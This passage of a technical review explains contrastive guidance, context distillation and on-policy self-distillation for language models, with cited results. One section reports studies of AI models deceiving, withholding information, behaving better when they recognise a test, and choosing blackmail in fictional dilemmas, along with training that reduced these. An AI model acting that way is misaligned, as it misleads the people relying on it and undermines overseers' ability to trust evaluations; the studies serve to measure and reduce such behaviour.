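Tao and Agrawal take a simpler approach. Their method uses the unprompted copy when the two distributions are similar and the unprompted copy is confident. Otherwise, it uses the prompted copy if that copy is confident, and contrasts the two if not. They found that choosing between the copies was usually enough and that the contrast was rarely needed.

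### When the document is wrong

Jiang and colleagues object that the earlier methods assume the document is trustworthy. They treat these methods as one family that shares a guidance formula and differs only in the rule for setting γ. For any two tokens, the log-odds after guidance are (1 − γ) times the unprompted log-odds plus γ times the prompted log-odds. The result lies between the two copies' log-odds when γ is between 0 and 1, and goes past the prompted copy's when γ is above 1.

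If the unprompted copy prefers the true answer and the prompted copy prefers a false one from the document, the preference switches somewhere between γ = 0 and γ = 1, and raising γ above 1 only strengthens the false answer. If the document is right and ordinary prompting already gives its answer, γ doesn't need to exceed 1. Amplification can correct an answer only in cases like the World Cup example, where the document moves the model in the right direction but not far enough.

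Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move γ in either direction. It compares the highest probability in each copy. If the prompted copy's is higher, γ is 1 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and otherwise it is 1 minus the divergence. Applied to the World Cup example, the methods give:

| Method | γ | Probability of "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 1 | 0.40 |
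| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| AdaCAD | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| COIECD, α = 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| ARR | 0.91 | 0.36 |

ARR moves the wrong way here because the unprompted copy gives the outdated answer a probability of 0.80, while the prompted copy gives no answer more than 0.50. Its rule uses confidence as a sign of reliability, which fails when a model is confident about something that has since changed.

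To test how models handle wrong documents, Jiang and colleagues first asked each of four models about thousands of facts, in three phrasings and without a document. For each model, they then took 400 facts it knew and supplied a document with a false answer. Ordinary prompting gave the correct answer in 1.0% to 5.3% of cases, depending on the model, and no earlier contrastive method exceeded 3.3%. ARR reached 15.8% to 33.3%, still failing on at least two thirds of the questions.

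Most of this damage therefore came from supplying the document, so amplification could add little to it. When the document contained the false claim that the capital of France is Lyon, all four models answered "Lyon" with both ordinary prompting and the earlier contrastive methods.

When the document was right and the models had got the fact wrong without it, ARR raised Llama3-8B's score from 59.5% to 75.0% but lowered the other three models' scores by 2 to 4 points. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain on wrong documents as involving no sacrifice in these cases.

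Context-aware decoding did much worse on those same facts, even though the document contained the correct answer. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 21.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 89.5% to 25.8%. Many of the errors that Jiang and colleagues describe concern length and format. Llama3-8B tended to continue past the answer, copying a sentence about Sudan's pyramids instead of stopping at "Sudan". Qwen2.5-7B stopped early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B produced strings of underscores and scraps of website text. The scoring required an exact match, so it counted an overlong correct answer as wrong, but the errors still show that the log-ratio includes the document's effect on when the model stops and how it writes, and that amplification strengthens these effects too.

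### Where the gains come from

Two re-tests of contrastive decoding examined such side effects directly in vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. The methods tested aim to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the image, by contrasting a normal run with one that should make such errors more likely. In the second run, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. All three use γ above 1 and a plausibility threshold. Neither re-test used documents, but the same controls would work for them.

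In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested VCD on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "Yes" for half of them. On one subset, LLaVA-v1.5-7B said "Yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another subset, the model already said "Yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

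This happened because the model mostly answered "No" in the baseline context, where the image was noisy, so subtracting those predictions favoured "Yes" whatever the real image contained. Yin and colleagues tried two sham methods on the first subset. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6%, and changing close decisions to "Yes" gave 89.6%, more than VCD.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) dropped the contrast and instead added the same number to the log-odds of "Yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best number gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% to 85.89% for the three contrastive methods. They chose that number using the test questions, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

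A fairer control applied each method's own average shift to every image. This raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, and made almost no difference for ICD. The variation between images, which should have been the useful part of the contrast, therefore lowered accuracy or had almost no effect.

They also checked whether the contrast pushed false "Yes" answers down more than true ones. A score of 0.5 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean perfect separation. VCD scored 0.52 and pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "Yes". ICD scored 0.64 and SID 0.69, so Bendre and colleagues go too far in calling the correction unrelated to hallucination. But SID still favoured "Yes" for both groups, though less strongly for the false answers, and ICD's shifts were too small to change many answers.

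When the baseline is random sampling, much of the remaining gain comes from the plausibility threshold, which removes improbable tokens and so brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. On a subset where LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers were fairly balanced, Yin and colleagues measured 83.8% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the threshold alone and 86.6% with VCD. On a harder subset, the figures were 75.1%, 76.3% and 76.4%. The threshold produced more than half of the gain on the first subset and nearly all of it on the second.

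Bendre and colleagues found a similar result for image captions. The share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an object not in the image was 57.4% with plain sampling, 57.2% with VCD, 53.4% with the threshold alone, 51.8% with SID and 50.0% with greedy decoding. When they replaced VCD's contrast with random noise of similar size and kept the threshold, the share fell to 51.4%.

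## Training prompted behaviour into the weights: context distillation

Guidance during generation needs the context and a second run of the model for every request. Context distillation instead trains the unprompted copy to behave like the prompted one, so users can then leave the context out.

Context distillation comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had found that a prompt of about 4,600 words made a plain language model behave like an assistant. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. It took up space in the model's limited input and added computation to each request.

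### The loss

Askell and colleagues explain that fine-tuning a model on the prompt, the obvious alternative to context distillation, has a different effect from prompting. Fine-tuning continues the model's training with the prompt as the training text, so the model learns to expect texts of that kind. A prompted model instead predicts what comes next given that the prompt has already appeared.

They illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its input, a model gives 64 a probability of nearly 1 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, although it soon predicts the pattern once a sequence has started. The prompt is also a tiny dataset, so fine-tuning on it risks damaging the model's other abilities.

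Context distillation trains on the prompt's effect instead. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model with its weights fixed, p_θ is the model in training, and X is text from a large corpus. At each position in the text, the teacher predicts the next token with C in front and the student predicts it without C. The loss is the forward KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over positions.

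In the three-token example from the first section, a student that starts as a copy of the teacher has a loss of 0.21. Training reduces the loss towards zero by lowering the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.3 and raising that of B from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives the distribution at γ = 1. Context distillation therefore stores the effect of ordinary prompting in the weights without amplifying it.

### Anthropic's recipe

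Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used distilled models as the starting point for further training on human preferences. They followed the earlier recipe:

1. Take half of the text from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Turn each Stack Exchange question into a user's message and a top-rated answer into the assistant's reply. Put the prompt in front of every text.
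2. Run a model with 52 billion parameters over the result. For each token after the prompt, store the 50 highest log-probabilities and the tokens they belong to.
3. Run the student over the same text without the prompt, and minimise the KL divergence from the stored probabilities to the student's. A 51st category holds the combined probability of all other tokens.

The training used 350 million tokens. Askell and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so keeping probabilities for only 50 of them saves a lot of storage. The student learns how much probability the remaining tokens should have in total, but not how to divide it among them.

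Students of every size learned from the same 52-billion-parameter teacher. The prompt was the only difference between the largest student and its teacher. The smaller students were also learning from a more capable model, so their gains don't measure the effect of the prompt alone.

In the 2021 experiments, distillation lowered automated toxicity scores in the larger models about as much as the prompt did. When people compared responses from the prompted and distilled 52-billion-parameter models, they preferred the distilled model's 46% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

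Distillation also worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt, but this advantage mostly disappeared when both models received a short prompt. Perhaps the fine-tuned model had learned the behaviour and only needed a cue to start it, like the model that had learned to count.

### Instructions, examples and worked steps

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the method into a general way of teaching tasks. A teacher template and a student template convert the same request x into two different inputs, T(x) and S(x). The teacher's input has detailed instructions, explanations or examples, while the student's has little or nothing beyond the request. An answer extractor, f, selects the part of the teacher's response that the student should learn, such as the final answer without the working. Training maximises the average of

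log p_θ(f(y) | S(x)),

where the teacher writes y after reading T(x).

Their main results were:

| What only the teacher had | Measure | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and examples | Word overlap with reference answers | 43.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
| Four example database queries | Exact match, % | 27.7 | 0.3 | 22.1 |
| Eight example database queries | Exact match, % | 28.2 | 0.3 | 27.9 |
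| Written steps for eight-digit addition | Correct, % | 93 | 0 | 95 |

In the first row, the student received only the bare input, without instructions specifying the task. Much of its gain may therefore have come from learning which task went with which kind of input, rather than from getting better at the task.

For the database queries, Snell and colleagues also tried fine-tuning directly on the examples. This scored 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight, well below distillation. Distillation probably does better in part because the model generates new questions and answers them with the examples in its prompt, which turns a few examples into many.

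Some of the teacher's instructions explained why certain answers were right or wrong. Distilling these explanations tended to help the student more on tasks where they had helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75 across ten tasks.

The addition experiment began with a small model that had learned from 500 worked examples to write out the steps of a sum. The extractor kept only the answer, so the student had to learn to add without writing out the steps. The two copies therefore differed in more than their inputs, since the teacher could also do intermediate work before answering. More conventional training on the same data reached 72% with one method and 61% with another. A much larger model gained less from the same treatment, going from 1% to 17% on eight-digit sums, though it also improved from 17% to 30% on simple word problems involving addition.

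### Facts from documents

The context can also be a document whose facts the model should remember. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) had a model write questions about a passage and answer them with the passage in view. The teacher computed its probabilities for each answer token given the passage and the question, and the student learned to match those probabilities without seeing the passage.

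The teacher and student shared one network. Training changed only the student's adapter, a set of added weights, so switching the adapter off recovered the teacher.

They tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four collections: Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Without the passages, Llama-3-8B averaged 36% before training and 88.4% after distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers gave 80.7%. The original model averaged 89.2% when given seven retrieved passages with each question, only slightly more than the distilled model scored without them.

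Using a larger model as the teacher did not improve results. When Llama-3-70B wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities, the 8B student averaged 87.8%. A 14B Qwen model's score fell from about 88% to 84% when a 72B Qwen model replaced it as teacher. Kujanpää and colleagues think the student's training went into imitating the larger model's style. When the teacher and student have identical weights, there is no such difference in style at the start of training, although the passage can still affect how the teacher writes.

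Learning the documents lowered Llama-3-8B's score on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 38.3% to 34.0%. Making half of the training data general requests, with no passage for either copy, limited this loss because the student had to keep matching the original model on those requests. The score recovered to 37.2%, and accuracy on the document questions dropped by less than a point.

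### Full distributions or sampled text

The student can learn from the teacher's whole distribution at each position or only from the token that the teacher happened to write. The two are closely related. If P is the teacher's distribution and Q the student's, the average loss on sampled tokens is

average of −log Q(v), for v drawn from P = entropy of P + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy of P doesn't depend on the student, so both losses update the student in the same direction on average, but training on sampled tokens makes the updates noisier. Where the context has no effect, the two distributions are identical at the start of training, and the full-distribution loss doesn't change the student. Training on a sampled token still raises that token's probability, and these unwanted changes cancel only over many samples.

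Kujanpää and colleagues argue that this noise makes ordinary fine-tuning slower and more damaging to existing knowledge. In their experiments, fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 31.9%, compared with 34.0% for distillation. When both methods used low-temperature answers, training on full distributions scored 87.3% on the document questions, compared with 80.7% for training on sampled tokens. The full-distribution method also flattened both copies' probabilities, which gives improbable tokens more weight in the loss. Without this flattening, its best score dropped by only 1.6 points, so flattening probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

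Snell and colleagues drew 100 tokens from the teacher at each position. This saves memory, but a token with a probability of 1% will be missing from about 37% of these samples.

Sampled text has practical advantages too. Developers can read it, discard bad responses and use it to train a model with a different vocabulary.

### Policies that disappear before training

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used sampled text to train its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers start with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They put the relevant part of the company's safety policy in the system prompt and have the model respond to a request. A second model, also given the policy, scores the responses, and the developers filter out the poor ones. They then delete the policy from the input and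 fine-tune the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer.

In the original form of context distillation, the student learns only how the prompt changes its predictions on other text. Here the teacher's reasoning discusses the policy, so the student also learns to recall what the policy says.

OpenAI found that the resulting model, o1, resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from fine-tuning on examples with the policy deleted from the prompt, because the two models differ in many other ways. o1's training also ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model that could read the policy scored o1's responses.

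When the prompted copy's responses are filtered, the student learns that copy's distribution restricted to the responses that pass. For example, if the prompted copy follows the policy 80% of the time and the filter catches every failure, the student trains only on successes and may end up more compliant than the prompted copy.

The training also does not necessarily replace the model's earlier behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour can persist after this kind of training and attributes it to the base model.

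OpenAI kept the method for GPT-5 but changed the instructions in the temporary prompt. The earlier prompt asked the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and the new one added a third option, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). In a controlled comparison, models trained the new way were safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. Their safe responses to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The two methods also used different rewards in reinforcement learning, so this comparison again can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

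Another application aimed to stop models from deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training on a short set of principles against deception cut the rate of this behaviour from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 situations unlike those in the training data.

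In conversations that resembled ordinary use, however, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested. OpenAI found that removing this recognition from a model's reasoning made it deceive more often, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, comes closer to separating the effect of the prompt from that of the filter. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, filtered to include only those in which it behaved well. This reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%.

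They then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses, applied the same kind of filter, and removed the instructions before training. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of training responses, but with the instructions it more often explained its choice in terms of ethics and values. Datasets cut to the same size gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

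Temporary instructions alone worked less well in a second dataset, where users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote each response with such instructions in place, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in its input. The constitution is Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Training on the rewritten responses reduced the rate of harmful actions to about 1%. Training on the original responses left it at 19%, barely better than no training at all. The constitution text used for rewriting is also left out during training, so this is still a form of context distillation.

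### The choice of requests

A student learns the effect of a context only on the requests it trains on, and it may associate that effect with the wrong feature of those requests. Snell and colleagues assigned a number to each of four tasks and trained a student to do each task when given its number instead of the instructions. They then shuffled the numbers and trained the student again.

In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student reached 68% accuracy with the correct number but still scored 61% with the wrong one, because it had learned to recognise the task from the input and ignore the number. In the other version, every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks. Accuracy was 70% with the correct number and 16% with the wrong one, so this student was using the number.

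Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale. Training on fictional dilemmas that resembled the test greatly reduced harmful actions in the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader assessment. The requests in the advice dataset looked much less like the test, yet training on it matched the best test result with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million and did better on the broader assessment.

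For documents, the useful requests are ones the model answers differently when the passage is in its prompt. Kujanpää and colleagues note that loosely related questions do no harm but waste computation, since the two copies already answer them the same way.

### The limits of off-policy training

All of these methods distil on text that the student didn't write, taken from a corpus, the teacher or the model before training. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, which it has had little training to do. If it departs from what the teacher would write at 1% of tokens, about 87% of its 200-token responses will contain at least one departure, and each departure can lead it further from the text it trained on.

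Kujanpää and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by generating answers at a high temperature, which introduces occasional errors. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities at each position, so it doesn't learn to repeat the errors and can learn how to recover from them. Raising the temperature increased average accuracy from 87.3% to 88.4%, though more varied answers could have helped for other reasons. The errors also came from the original model, so they may differ from those the student makes after training.

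When the student can't match the teacher exactly, forward KL penalises it more for missing something the teacher might write than for adding something the teacher almost never would. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.999 and 0.001 has a loss of 0.37. If we swap the two distributions, so that the student gives the second token 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the loss is 0.10. An imperfect student therefore tends to spread its probability too widely, and it will sometimes generate tokens that the teacher almost never would.

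The student can't match the teacher exactly if the teacher's context varies and the request doesn't indicate which context was used. If there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives one of them 90% probability in half of the contexts and the other 90% in the rest, the student with the lowest forward KL gives each answer 50%. This is the average of the teacher's distributions, even though the teacher strongly favours one answer in every context. On-policy training instead uses text that the student generates and the teacher scores, and it usually also reverses the direction of the divergence.

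## Scoring the model's own attempts: on-policy self-distillation

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the training text without the context, and the teacher only provides a next-token distribution at each position for the student to move towards. The student therefore trains on its own mistakes, which it doesn't do in off-policy methods.

Three groups published versions of the method in January 2026. The versions differ mainly in the teacher's context. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher worked solutions to maths problems. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gave it feedback on the student's attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gave it an expert's answer to the same request.

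### The training loop

One training step goes as follows:

1. The student answers the request x without the context c. Its answer is y.
2. The training program puts c into the input, appends y and runs the network over the combined text. This gives the teacher's distribution at every position in y.
3. The program compares the two copies' distributions at each position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

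The second step is fast because a network can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

With reverse KL, the loss is

L(θ) = average over y from p_θ(·|x) of Σₜ KL( p_θ(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(·|c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ),

where p_θ is the student and p_T the teacher. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise, as Hübotter and colleagues point out, training could also close the gap by making the prompted copy ignore its context. The context may exist before the student answers, like a demonstration, or depend on the answer, like feedback. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers both cases with one formula.

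### The log-ratio as a reward

For whole responses, the reverse KL is the average of log p_θ(y|x) − log p_T(y|c,x) over the student's own responses. This is the negative of their average log-ratio, so the student reduces the divergence by writing responses with higher log-ratios.

The update rule is also the same as in reinforcement learning. The weights affect the loss in two ways, through the responses that the student writes and through the term log p_θ(y|x) inside the average. The second effect averages to zero, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. The gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, is therefore

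∇L = average of [log p_θ(y|x) − log p_T(y|c,x)] ∇ log p_θ(y|x).

A basic reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient, has the model write a response, gives it a reward r(y), and moves the weights along r(y) ∇ log p_θ(y|x). Moving against the gradient of L is the same rule with

r(y) = log p_T(y|c,x) − log p_θ(y|x),

which is the log-ratio. In the three-token example, the student gets +0.69 for writing B, −0.69 for A and 0 for C.

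This reward shrinks as the student learns. Once the student matches the teacher, every log-ratio is zero and training has nothing left to change. A reward computed once from the original unprompted copy would behave differently, since the student could maximise it by always writing the single response with the highest log-ratio. Developers usually prevent this kind of collapse with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy is then proportional to

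p_u(y) × [p_c(y) / p_u(y)]^(1/β),

which is the whole-response form of guidance with γ = 1/β. A penalty of β = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and β = 0.5 gives γ = 2.

In practice, the programs minimise the divergence at each position separately, so the gradient for a token ignores the log-ratios that follow it. In the earlier two-token example, the copies agree on the first token but disagree on what follows N. The whole-response gradient would at first make N less likely, because that reduces the later disagreement, while the per-position gradient doesn't change the first token's probabilities. Both end at the teacher's distribution if the student can match it exactly. Hübotter et al. and Shenfeld et al. each tried including the later log-ratios and found no measurable gain.

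The choice of divergence mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with forward KL, its accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition, rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps. With reverse KL, it rose to only 37.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forward KL worked best, while Hübotter and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

One likely reason is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it pushes only weakly on tokens that the student almost never writes. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.001, and both give the rest to one other token. The push on the right token's logit is 0.90 with forward KL and 0.009 with reverse KL. The equivalence with reinforcement learning is exact only for reverse KL, so it is only a loose description of the best-performing versions.

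### The In-Context Assumption

The algebra shows that training raises the log-ratio, but not that a high log-ratio is worth having. Shenfeld and colleagues supply an argument for this by starting from an unknown reward r. They suppose that each update maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, p_k. The best next policy is then

p\*(y|x) proportional to p_k(y|x) exp(r(y)/β),

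and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β [log p\*(y|x) − log p_k(y|x)] + constant.

Since p\* is unknown, the prompted model is used in its place. This relies on the In-Context Assumption that a model with an expert demonstration in its input approximates the best next policy: p\*(y|x) ≈ p(y|c,x). The unknown reward then equals the log-ratio, up to scale and a constant.

The assumption requires the prompted model to earn nearly the highest possible reward and to stay about as close to the current model as any policy that earns that much. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both requirements on ToolAlpaca, where a model must turn a user's request into the correct call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% right without a demonstration and 100% with one. They also read 50 of the prompted model's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid.

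The model could have got its perfect score by copying, because each demonstration answered the same request and so contained the correct call. Reading the model's reasoning was the more useful check, since a model that only copied the call might have given poor reasons for it.

The second part of the assumption requires the prompted model to be about as close to the original as the closest successful policy is. The prompted model's divergence from the original was 0.68 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), against 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. This shows that the prompted model is closer than one alternative, but the divergence of the closest successful policy was not measured.

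### Learning without forgetting

Staying close to the original model should help preserve its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks separately and then measured its average score on six general benchmarks. Before training, the average was 65.5.

| Task | Task score before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | General score after fine-tuning | General score after self-distillation |
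|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

They also trained one model on the three tasks in turn. With self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills while learning new ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each task fell soon after training moved to the next.

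The test of fact learning used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, against 80% for fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. The teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer to the question. When it contained only the article, the 89% score fell to 75%, below fine-tuning.

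The method needs a model that can make good use of its context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, but a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to train as fine-tuning.

Some students learned to refer to the context as well as learning its content. They began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly removed these phrases, but Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix.

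### Worked solutions

Zhao and colleagues gave the teacher a maths problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. They compared their method with fine-tuning on the solutions and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. GRPO compares several attempts at a problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

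The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions, in percent.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation shows a clear advantage over GRPO only for the smallest model. The averages in its "best" column use the highest score on each competition separately, so no single version of a model achieved them. At step 100, the two larger self-distilled models scored slightly below GRPO's best.

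The reduction in computation is much clearer. Self-distillation used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

Besides the solution, the two copies also differed in whether they used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned it off for the student and on for the teacher because this gave the best results. The student was therefore also learning from the difference between the modes, and they did no training run with that difference but without the solution.

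### Feedback on the attempt

Hübotter and colleagues built the teacher's context after each attempt, without needing an outside expert. The context could include an error message from running the student's program and, if another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution.

On-policy self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The training used the same problems as the test, with half of the unit tests hidden, so these scores don't measure performance on new problems.

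In a second set of experiments, the only feedback was a successful attempt. Across five tasks and two models, self-distillation averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. One of the ten comparisons, Olmo3-7B on chemistry, accounts for more than two thirds of that difference.

The choice of teacher weights had a large effect. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, the best accuracy on the programming problems was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a teacher that kept the original weights and 50.6% with one whose weights changed slowly. In these stable versions, the teacher's and student's weights diverge during training, so the log-ratio also reflects what the student has learned so far.

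### System prompts

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to system prompts, using reverse KL and a teacher with the original weights. The medical prompt tells the model that it is a knowledgeable medical assistant and should choose the best answer and explain it, but contains no medical facts. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 multiple-choice medical questions. The off-policy method is ordinary context distillation on the teacher's responses.

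| Model | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The on-policy students did best, but the comparison doesn't show how much of their lead came from training on their own text, because the off-policy method also used forward KL instead of reverse KL.

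A bigger puzzle is that every student beat the prompted model it was imitating. With Llama-3.2-3B, the on-policy student scored ten points above its teacher's accuracy of about 66%, even though the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's distribution.

### Why students might beat the prompted model

In separate experiments, Ye and colleagues used the same loop to teach models lessons from their earlier attempts at maths problems and games, and the students again did better than the prompted models. They suggest this is because the students train on problems the original model never saw. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), from the same group, add in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that the teacher acts as a reward model, which lets the student generalise beyond what the teacher can do with the context.

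This explanation is incomplete for the medical questions because the loss doesn't use the correct answers, so any improvement has to come from the model's own probabilities. A student might improve by learning the regular part of the prompt's effect without learning the teacher's more erratic errors, but the experiments don't test this.

The gain may also have little to do with medicine, since fifty training steps on exam questions could teach a model to finish within the 512-token limit and put its answer in the required format. Format probably explains much of a larger gain on another task, where models judged whether texts were offensive or hateful. Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% on these yes-or-no questions without a prompt, which suggests that many replies had no usable answer. The safety prompt repeated the required answer format, and the on-policy student scored 83.1%.

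Ye and colleagues' choice of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, also helped the students. They saved one every two steps and averaged the three with the highest test accuracy, an advantage the prompted model didn't have. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so this selection could add a few points but probably not ten. Dong and colleagues used the final checkpoint in text-based games and their students still beat the prompted model, so selection can't explain every case.

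A partial replication gives more reason for doubt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built on Ye and colleagues' code and used the same datasets, but optimised a system prompt for each model and averaged the last three checkpoints. In seven of their eight system-prompt experiments, the student scored slightly below the prompted model. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, where the student scored 74.8% and the prompted model 73.2%.

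For that model, the two studies' students scored similarly, at 76.3% and 74.8%, although their teachers had scored 66.4% and 73.2%. Much of the first student's ten-point lead over its teacher may therefore reflect a prompt that suited the model badly. The similar student scores may also mean that some of the student's gain depends little on how good the prompt is.

Ye and colleagues compared the student with the unprompted model, the prompted model and an off-policy student, but none of these comparisons isolates what the prompt's content contributed. A better control would be a student trained with a placebo context, such as an irrelevant text of the same length and format, on the same questions and for the same number of steps. If that student also reached 75%, the medical instructions would have contributed little to the result. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*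 (2026) uses a similar control for maths, with a worked answer to 1 + 1 as the context. An empty context would be less useful, because the two copies would start out identical and the student would have almost nothing to learn.

The results from programming are easier to explain. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the teacher solved 42.5% of the problems before training, and the student reached 48.3%. The unit tests supplied new information about which programs worked, and the teacher received fresh feedback after every attempt.

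### Answers the student never writes

Because the teacher scores only what the student writes, it can't directly show the student a good answer that the student would never begin. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* by sorting maths problems by how often the untrained model solved them in 128 attempts. On-policy training beat off-policy training on problems the untrained model solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it never solved, on-policy training helped only marginally, even though the prompted copy did much better on them and off-policy students learned a good deal from that copy.

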